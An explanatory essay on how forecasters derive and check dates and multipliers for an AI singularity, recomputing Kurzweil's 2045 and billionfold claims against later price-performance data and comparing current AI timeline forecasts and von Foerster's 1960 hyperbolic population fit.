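# How forecasters derive and test exact dates and multipliers for an AI singularity

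## What does a date for the singularity claim?

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change too fast and too deep for unaided humans to follow. In most versions, artificial intelligence becomes able to do the work of the people who design machines, so the pace of progress no longer depends on how quickly people think. Some forecasters attach a year to the prediction, and a few also attach a multiplier. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, has predicted since 2005 that the singularity will arrive in 2045, and he expects intelligence to have multiplied millions or billions of times by then. His dates were still circulating in November 2026, when a Croatian newspaper carried Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), a translated magazine column whose title means "Humans will reach the singularity within 19 years".

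Writers use the word "singularity" for at least four different things, so a reader has to know which one a date refers to before checking it.

### Four senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity or has no defined value, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the term to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stan Ulam recalled him saying that accelerating technology was approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

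The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires only that this feedback loop closes, and doesn't depend on a curve or a trend in computer prices. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* later distinguished explosions driven by better software alone, by better software and chip designs, and by both of these plus more chip production.

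Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, kept Good's mechanism but focused on prediction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours have arrived. He thought science fiction writers had already run into this problem when their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine.

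Kurzweil gave 2045 as the date of the Singularity in both 2005 and 2024, but he defined the event differently each time. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), the merger of humans and machines is "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the Singularity is the merger itself, in which layers of artificial neurons in the cloud extend people's brains. Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor there and denies that any rate of change will become infinite.

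In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted most ideas about the singularity into three schools and pointed out that their strong claims contradict each other. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what happens once smarter-than-human minds exist. Good's argument implies that progress speeds up sharply at that point, because the designers then think at the speed of transistors. A forecaster who extends today's computing trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 therefore contradicts both Vinge and Good.

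This objection doesn't apply to a date for the start of a singularity. A date for something well after the start needs a further argument that the old curve continues. Kurzweil needs such an argument because he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and then extends the trend another sixteen years, to 2045. He could reply that the trend already includes the feedback, since he explains the falling cost of computing by each advance making the next one easier to design. That reply works only if feedback through superhuman engineers produces the same curve as feedback through human ones.

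### What a bare year leaves out

To test the claim "the singularity will come in 2045", a reader also needs to know what event the forecaster means, how probable the forecaster thinks it is, what conditions the forecast depends on, and how to decide whether the event happened.

The choice of event can move a date by most of a century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor", which requires that the economy actually puts the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question without changing its definition can shift the answers by another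 10 to 15 years. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has also been attached to two different events. He predicts that an AI will pass a valid Turing test that year, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by text conversation alone. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports the prediction as computers reaching the level of human intelligence. Kurzweil thinks that the first implies the second, but someone who doubts that would have to grade them separately.

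Forecasters also differ in the probability they attach to a date, and some attach none. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which means a chance above 50% by the end of 2000. Vinge said that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That gives a range, but one reader could take "surprised" to mean a 20% chance of arrival outside it and another could take it to mean 2%. In 2005 Kurzweil "set the date" without giving a probability.

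Forecasters often leave conditions unstated because they have not settled them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, in April 2025. In its second-quarter update of 2026, the group admitted that its earlier forecasts were ambiguous. The supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters had been assuming no such slowdown. The group now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, but it means that a law delaying AI by five years would not make the forecast wrong.

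Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Alan Turing never specified how to run his test, so when Kurzweil bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the two wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil describes as much harder than other interpretations. Those rules make his 2029 prediction gradable. He offers nothing comparable for 2045, and it is hard to see how he could, since he defines that event partly by our inability to comprehend it. Vinge allowed four routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which is that the link between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users "may reasonably be considered" superhumanly intelligent. That wording doesn't specify who decides, and a generous judge might have ruled years ago that this had already happened.

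Even a precisely defined milestone can be hard to verify. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI whose developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. This depends on the company's preference, and outsiders may never see the company make that choice.

### One forecast, three years

A forecaster who is honest about uncertainty spreads probability over many years. In the invented example below, all the probability is on five dates to keep the arithmetic simple.

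| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2030 | 15% | 45% |
| 2034 | 15% | 60% |
| 2045 | 20% | 80% |
| 2070 | 20% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median is 2034, the first year by which the forecaster gives at least a 50% chance that the singularity will have happened. The mean, which averages the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2041. A journalist could report any of the three as "the forecast".

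New opinions also affect the mean, median and mode differently. If the last 20% moves from 2070 to 2120, the mean rises ten years to 2051, while the median and mode don't change. If the last 20% changes to "never", the mean no longer exists, so forecasters have good reason to prefer medians when they think the event might never happen.

Confusion between mode and median has produced misleading headlines. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only his most likely year, or mode. When the group released a new model the following winter, several newspapers reported that it had retreated from its earlier forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland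 objected that the newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians, or with the output of a model that used Lifland's parameters rather than Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) moved from 2028 to December 2030. That is a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from the earlier mode instead of the earlier median would add a year to the delay without reflecting any change of opinion.

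A forecaster's belief can also differ from the model's output. In the second-quarter update, the model gave Brendan Halstead, another of the group's authors, a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and published 60% and 80% instead. His two probabilities are more informative than a single year because they also show that he leaves a 20% chance of it not arriving by January 2035.

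### Three kinds of growth

Arguments for a date usually rest on a growth curve, and three kinds of curve come up repeatedly.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, as in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If something doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. Kurzweil applies this arithmetic to information technology.

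In double-exponential growth, the exponential rate itself grows exponentially. In the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, for example, each number is the square of the one before it. The first step contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

Of the three curves, only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense, because it reaches infinity in a finite time. An example is 60 divided by the number of years left until year 6. From year 0 to year 5 the values are 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, and in year 6 the formula divides by zero. The first doubling takes three years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly six years.

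Early data may not be enough to distinguish the curves. An exponential that also starts at 10 and reaches 15 in year 2 is at 12.2 in year 1, when the hyperbola is at 12, and any realistic measurement error would hide that difference. By year 5 the exponential is at about 28 and the hyperbola is at 60. In year 6 the exponential is at about 34, and the hyperbola has no value.

The kind of curve also determines where a date can come from. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, and since no physical quantity becomes infinite, that date is the latest point at which the equation can still hold. An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every decade, so it contains no special date, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the chart. This contradicts Kurzweil's statement that in the early 2020s "we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". His own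 chart of computing power per dollar uses a logarithmic scale, on which the trend is roughly a straight line. To get 2045 from that line, he has to choose a level that matters and find when the line crosses it. He bases that level on a comparison between computers and brains, so the date can be no more reliable than the comparison.

### What a multiplier multiplies

The claim "a billion times more intelligent" is incomplete in the same way as a bare year. A multiplier is a ratio, so it needs a numerator, a denominator and a unit that applies to both.

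In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in the single year 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence as of 2005. In his calculations, he generally measures power by computing speed. In 2024, he wrote that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" compared with the biological brain. The switch from all of humanity to one person does not explain the smaller factor, because dividing both sides of the 2005 ratio by the number of people still leaves a factor of a billion. Either most of the machine intelligence stays outside human minds, or the later estimate is lower.

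The unit is the weakest part of a forecast that intelligence will grow a millionfold. A millionfold gain in calculations per second is a definite claim about hardware, but it becomes a claim about intelligence only with a rule for converting one into the other. The AI Futures Project uses a far smaller multiplier, coding uplift, which is the speed of software engineers with AI help divided by their speed without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift for 2026 is 2. People dispute that estimate, but they can at least agree on what they would have to measure.

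### Dates in circulation in late 2026

The table below lists some prominent current dates and the event each refers to. The medians for the Automated Coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought Kokotajlo's date forward from late 2029 and Lifland's from early 2032. The second-quarter update shortened the group's timelines slightly further. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast questions with written resolution criteria, and its values here are from the July 2026 question list. The panel figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026); superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.

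| Date | Event | Source | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | An AI passes a strict Turing test | Kurzweil | Single year, no probability; written rules exist |
| 2045 | Humans merge with AI and extend their minds millions-fold | Kurzweil | Single year, no probability, no rules |
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Personal medians, April 2026 |
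| August 2028 | "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus | Crowd forecast, about 1,800 people |
| October 2032 | "First general AI system" | Metaculus | Crowd forecast, about 1,900 people |
| 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute | Panel medians, on condition that AGI arrives before 2100 |
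| 2047 | Machines outperform humans at every task | AI Impacts survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Survey median, 2023 |
| 2116 | Full automation of labor | AI Impacts survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Survey median, 2023 |

The survey and the superforecasters both give 2047, but the agreement is a coincidence. The survey's forecast dates from 2023 and covers every task, including physical ones. The superforecasters' forecast is three years newer, excludes physical work and assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts' figure depends on the same assumption. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, so a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption is roughly a 40% chance without it, and the unconditional median is later than 2050.

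## How did Kurzweil get 2045 and a billionfold gain in intelligence?

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated how many calculations per second (cps) a human brain performs and multiplied that by the number of people. He put the Singularity in 2045 because he projected that the computing power the world buys in that year would be a billion times the human total. Some of his inputs can now be checked against twenty years of data.

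### The brain estimate

Kurzweil started from parts of the brain that engineers had already imitated in software. He took the computing power each imitation needed and scaled it up to the whole brain.

Kurzweil based his retina estimate on an analysis by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The image-processing layer of the retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion a second. Moravec, who had spent decades building robot vision systems, estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ (a billion) instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of neurons in this layer, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

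The second estimate concerns hearing. Lloyd Watts, who modelled the human auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand again gives about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. The third estimate comes from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. The simulation needed 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps.

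Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), ten to a hundred times higher, to be on the safe side. He also gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ cps for simulating every connection between neurons, but he thought that level of detail was necessary only for copying a particular person's mind.

The agreement between the three estimates, which Kurzweil argued corroborates them, is weaker evidence than it appears. All three are extrapolated from regions that handle sensation or movement, and rest on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron. If planning or language needs more computation than that, all three estimates are too low.

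For humanity he multiplied 10¹⁶ cps by a round ten billion people and got 10²⁶ cps.

### From brains to a year

In 2005 the world was spending about $10¹¹ a year on computation, and Kurzweil expected that to reach $10¹² (a trillion dollars) by 2030. He wrote that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s, so a year's spending would buy about 10²⁶ cps, which was his estimate for all human brains combined. Special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet might raise that to 10²⁹.

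Kurzweil set the singularity later than that, even though the machines bought in one year would already match the whole species, because that point "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He chose the point when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps, which he expected in the mid-2040s. A billion such purchases would provide 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the human species' 10²⁶ cps.

Kurzweil chose a billionfold gain as his threshold for profound change, and that choice determined the year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument, found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. It allowed that a billionfold gain might make some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on the blog Letters from Prometheus,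 adds that Kurzweil never explains why he preferred a billion to a million or a trillion. One possible reason is that the billionfold gain arrives when $1,000 buys as much computing as all of humanity has, but the two thresholds coincide only because he assumed spending of $1 trillion, a billion times $1,000.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's projections rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that progress compounds because each generation of a technology supplies better tools for designing the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. When one approaches its limit, another takes over. He counted five such technologies in computing (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits) and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to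 be the sixth.

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns this into equations. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c₁ to c₄ are constants. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth. To make the doubling times shrink, Kurzweil added N, the resources that the world devotes to computing, which also grow exponentially as N = c₃e^(c₄t). The second equation becomes

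dW/dt = c₂NV

and the solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], with one exponential inside another. The double exponential therefore depends on N. If spending levels off, the equation reverts to ordinary exponential growth. The model also has no diminishing returns: twice the resources always produce twice the rate of new knowledge. Kurzweil noted that another simple equation, dW/dt = W², reaches infinity at a finite date. He set it aside because finite matter and energy can hardly hold infinite knowledge.

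These equations contain no dates. For those he fitted a curve to the machines of the twentieth century, with S as the cps that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The right-hand side is −5 for 1900, which means $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds. For 2000 it is 9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations a second. The doubling time calculated from the formula is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2005, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045.

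Kurzweil took three dates from the curve. One brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and $1,000 would buy the equivalent of the whole human race around 2049. Recomputing the dates gives the same years. But he used the last condition to set the date of the Singularity, and the curve doesn't meet it until four years after 2045. In 2045, the curve gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second per $1,000, so the computing bought that year would be about 24 million times humanity's total, well short of a billion.

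The main text doesn't match the curve in the early 2030s either. The curve passes 10¹⁷ cps in 2026, and elsewhere in the same chapter Kurzweil says $1,000 will buy the equivalent of about a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ cps, by 2030. Going from 10¹⁷ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would require a doubling every five months. Perhaps the later figure includes the special-purpose chips and idle computers and the earlier one does not. A four-year discrepancy is small over forty years, but it means that 2045 is a rounded judgement rather than the formula's output.

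### What a dollar bought by 2023

Kurzweil has since published the data needed to check the curve. In his 2024 book, he wrote that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The two figures agree, because a gain of 11,200 times takes about 13.5 doublings, and 13.5 doublings in eighteen years is one every sixteen months. The curve implies a gain of about 220,000 times over those eighteen years, which is about twenty times the actual gain.

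In the interview Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil gave the latest point on his chart as 130 billion calculations per second (cps) per dollar, from a Google computer. He used the same number in a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, and gave 135 billion on the radio programme Science Friday. At the lower figure, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps in 2023. The curve gives 1.07 × 10¹⁶ for that year, about 80 times more. Slower growth since 2005 explains a factor of 20, and the other factor of 4 arises because the curve's 2005 value was already higher than his later data imply. If the curve's $1,000 means 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap to roughly 50 times. Letters from Prometheus also compared the forecast with Kurzweil's own data and found a shortfall of about a hundredfold.

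This comparison favors the forecast because it includes the gain from special-purpose chips, yet there is still a shortfall. In 2005 Kurzweil expected such chips to deliver up to a thousandfold gain on top of the curve, bringing its dates forward by eight years. The Google machine in his 2023 data, which Letters from Prometheus identifies as the TPU v5e, is a special-purpose chip for AI.

The later data also show little sign of shrinking doubling times. Kurzweil gives 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and a gain of 1.6 trillion times since 1959. Combined with the other figures, these give average doubling times of about 18 months from 1939 to 1959, 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and 16 months from 2005 to 2023. The 2005 curve gives averages of 27, 18 and 12 months for the same periods. Kurzweil now describes the chart as "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is how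 an ordinary exponential looks, whereas a double exponential would bend upward. The modest form of his law, that computing gets exponentially cheaper, has held up well, but he got 2045 from the stronger form, in which the exponential itself speeds up.

The record also counts against people who expected physical limits to slow progress early. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished his 2005 review, which pointed out that transistors would have to become smaller than atoms within about fifteen years and that the chip industry's plans allowed for only perhaps a hundredfold gain. By 2023, buyers had seen an 11,200-fold gain.

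Some readers of the same chart think the upward bend is still there. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an online post, added recent chips, fitted a double exponential by eye and got a doubling time of 0.93 years. The post argues that slower estimates capture only the current type of chip, which is levelling off before something new replaces it. That has happened before. Yet the best chip in the post's own table, Nvidia's H100, offers 1.29 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, about 80 times below Kurzweil's formula. That gap is about two powers of ten, which is easy to overlook on a chart covering some twenty. In the comments, a former chip designer calculated that successive hundredfold gains took six years (to 2003), nine years (to 2012) and eleven years (to 2023), so the doubling times were getting longer. Another commenter blamed Nvidia's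 profit margins and estimated that selling near manufacturing cost would make computing ten times cheaper, which would still leave the H100 about eight times below the formula.

The research group Epoch AI has the best figures for the current trend. It tracks how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, which is a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). The series covers only twelve quarters, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an earlier analysis, put the doubling time for machine-learning chips at 2.1 years.

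Epoch's spending figures also allow a test of how the appendix's equation treats resources, N. Quarterly spending on the chips Epoch tracks rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. If resources worked as they do in the equation, the growth rate should also have risen about sixteenfold, but nothing close to that happened. The test is rough because AI chips are only part of the world's computing and research takes years to reach the market.

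The table below shows how these rates change Kurzweil's dates. Every entry is calculated using his figures of 10¹⁶ cps per brain and a trillion dollars a year, and the last two columns start from 130 billion cps per dollar in 2023.

| Year's purchases, as a multiple of humanity's 10²⁶ cps | Kurzweil's 2005 curve | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2036 | 2039 |
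| A thousand | 2034 | 2049 | 2056 |
| A million | 2042 | 2062 | 2073 |
| A billion | 2049 | 2076 | 2090 |
| A trillion | 2055 | 2089 | 2107 |

The row for a billion is Kurzweil's own criterion. It would be met in about 2076 at his current doubling time of sixteen months, and in 2090 at Epoch's rate. The confidence interval for Epoch's rate alone gives a range of 2078 to 2114. In 2045, the year's purchases would be about 120 times humanity's total at Kurzweil's doubling time and about 10 times at Epoch's rate.

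### How much the brain estimate matters

Kurzweil responded to doubts about the brain figure by arguing that even a large error would barely change the date. If he had set the figure a thousand times too low, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A millionfold underestimate would delay it by fifteen years, and a billionfold underestimate by twenty-one.

Each further factor of a thousand adds a shorter delay than the one before it, which is possible only if doubling times keep shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, a thousandfold error would add ten doublings, or about 13 years, and millionfold and billionfold errors would add 27 and 40 years. At Epoch's rate, each factor of a thousand would add 17 years.

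This matters because Kurzweil's own estimates, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ cps, differ by a factor of 100,000. With doublings every sixteen months, reaching the highest estimate takes 22 years longer than reaching the lowest.

A lower estimate of the brain's computing power could bring the billionfold year closer to 2045, but it is unclear whether Kurzweil has adopted one. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he predicts a gain of millions of times without giving a cps figure for the brain, and Letters from Prometheus says he has consistently kept to 10¹⁶. Even if the brain needs only 10¹⁴ cps, as estimates based on the retina suggest, a billionfold year doesn't arrive until about 2067 at sixteen months per doubling.

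AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil compares the computing hardware produced in one year with all living human brains, when he should have counted all the hardware in operation that year. AI Impacts thought the difference was small in practice, and a rough calculation supports this. If machines last five years, spending is steady and price-performance doubles every sixteen months, the hardware in operation is about 2.3 times the latest year's output. Correcting the mistake would make Kurzweil's date only about a year and a half earlier.

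The absolute amounts are further from Kurzweil's forecast. At the end of 2025, buyers were spending $60 billion a quarter on AI chips, and each dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, the unit Epoch AI uses. If a calculation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, that spending adds about 4 × 10²² calculations per second of new AI hardware a year. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity, that equals four million brains, compared with the ten billion he expected in the early 2030s.

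### The software

Kurzweil agreed that hardware is necessary but not sufficient to produce a mind. He expected the software to come about a decade after the hardware, from reverse engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and that during the 2020s microscopic robots in the bloodstream would observe living brains from inside. He expected that by about 2025 researchers would have detailed models of the several hundred regions of the brain and could run the brain's methods on faster machines.

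Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had called this kind of reasoning a software "deus ex machina", meaning that an unspecified miracle solves the hard part. Kurzweil replied that he had specified a method, which was reverse-engineering the brain. He also argued that software improves exponentially, noting that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to solve one class of equations 300,000-fold between 1945 and 1985. But he estimated that software developers' productivity doubles only about every six years, compared with one year for hardware, and he admitted that algorithmic gains are less predictable.

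Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the plan in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They disputed the idea that our understanding of cognition grows exponentially along with the hardware. They described a "complexity brake", in which each advance takes more effort than the last because the further scientists get into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Faster computers don't solve this problem, because what is missing is scientific insight.

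Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had greatly overestimated how complex the brain's design is, an argument he had already made in his 2005 book. After compression, the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, while a full list of the brain's connections would take about a million times more. The genome therefore can't specify each connection, so it must contain comparatively simple rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, with chance and learning supplying the rest. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

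This is a good answer to someone who thinks that engineers must work out each connection separately. It is a weaker answer to the complexity brake itself, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The size of the genome limits the length of the instructions but is little help in estimating how many years it takes to work out why the resulting brain can think. AI Impacts concluded that settling the dispute would require better measures of progress in neuroscience. It added that Kurzweil never expressed software progress in years, so nobody could tell whether the software would arrive in time.

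AI then advanced by a method that neither side had relied on. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits the breakthroughs since the mid-2010s to neural networks with many layers, which are loosely modelled on the brain and became practical once computing and training data were cheap enough. He counts it as an advantage that they let people "solve problems without understanding them". Allen's brake slows people who must understand the brain before they can build a mind, so it has less force against a method that skips this step. Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would matter enormously, but these systems did not come from the detailed brain models whose availability he had used to time the software.

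### Billions, trillions and millions

Kurzweil's 2005 book also speaks of "trillions", a third multiplier next to the billionfold of 2005 and the "millions-fold" of 2024.

| Claim | What grows | Compared with | Calculation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion times (2005, chapter 3) | Machine computing bought in the year 2045 | All human brains in 2005 | 10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ |
| "Trillions" of times (2005, chapter 3 and the jacket) | Human intelligence after merging with machines | Human intelligence today | None given with the claim |
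| "Many millions-fold" (2024) | A person's mind in 2045 | The same person's biological brain | None given with the claim |

Kurzweil uses both "trillions" and "a billion" in the same chapter, a few pages apart. On the 2005 curve, the computing power bought in a year doesn't reach a trillion times humanity's capacity until 2055, so "trillions" may refer to the period after 2045, though Kurzweil doesn't say so.

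The hardware trend also falls short of the more modest 2024 claim if the brain runs at 10¹⁶ cps. A millionfold extension would then need 10²² cps, which would cost about $830,000 per person in 2045 if price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months. Only a wealthy few could afford that. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ cps, the extension would cost $8,300, which many people could afford.

### What the shortfall means for 2029

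Kurzweil's other date, 2029 for human-level AI, depends much less on the price curve. The $1,000 threshold marks when an ordinary buyer can afford a brain's worth of computing, but a company building an AI can spend far more. At Kurzweil's 2023 figure, 10¹⁶ cps cost about $77,000. Such a company could still afford hardware 80 times more expensive than he forecast, so the higher price alone is no reason to move the date.

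Having enough hardware doesn't guarantee a human-level mind either. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, nearly complete when the 2005 book went to press, had a projected speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ cps. Kurzweil noted that this already exceeded the lower estimates for the brain, yet nobody had software that could run a human-level mind on it. His estimate also covers only the computing needed to run a finished mind, not the computing developers use to find or train one.

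The shortfall does reverse the order of events he expected. In 2005 he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by around 2020, leaving a decade for the software to catch up. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 won't buy that much, 10¹⁶ cps, until about 2031, two years after the software was due. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and needs that much computing power, it will cost more to run than he planned, and fewer copies will be able to run at once. That would slow the growth in machine intelligence he expects between 2029 and 2045.

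Computing in 2023 had reached only the level that Kurzweil's 2005 appendix projected for about 2017. This removes one of his arguments for confidence, because in 2024 he cited the 11,200-fold gain and concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

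## Can a curve fitted to history give the date of a singularity?

Unlike Kurzweil's price curve, a hyperbola has a built-in date, the year in which its equation becomes infinite. Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to world population, lists of turning points in evolution, and world economic output. Most of their dates fall between 2026 and 2047.

### A doomsday in November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They suspected that a human population's growth rate might rise with its size, because people communicate and a larger population can cooperate on better ways of feeding and protecting itself. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

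In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, N. Total growth is the growth rate times N, which gives

dN/dt = kN²

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives

1/N = 1/N₀ − kt

where N₀ is the population at time zero. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero when t = 1/(kN₀). If we call that date t*, the solution is N = 1/(k(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at t*. Any power of N above 1 in the original equation would also produce a finite date. With a power of exactly 1, the growth is exponential and the date disappears.

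The 1960 paper let the data choose the power. Its authors fitted a date, a scale and an exponent to about two dozen estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple solution. The stated error on the date was ±5.5 years, which gives a range from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

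An error that large rules out naming an exact day. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its second decimal place covers about four days. One of them, 13 November, is von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of that date a joke. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which covered the paper when it came out, von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population in any year. He was using the equation to argue for birth control. The paper itself proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

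The table compares the fitted equation with the actual population.

| Year | Fitted equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | just under 8 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.06 billion |

This was a good forecast for several decades. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms checked 1994, halfway to the date, and found that the population was larger than the equation predicted. Even in 2000, the equation's estimate was only about 12% too high.

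The population growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The equation needed only 1.7% in 1968 but 14% by 2020. Because population had started slightly ahead of the curve and was growing faster than the curve required, it did not fall behind until the mid-1990s. This is probably why writers disagree about when the forecast failed. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) says that population began to diverge from the hyperbola in the early 1970s, while the online tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000. The forecast depended on a rising growth rate, but anyone who checked only the size of the population would have thought it was on track for about 25 years after that rate began to fall.

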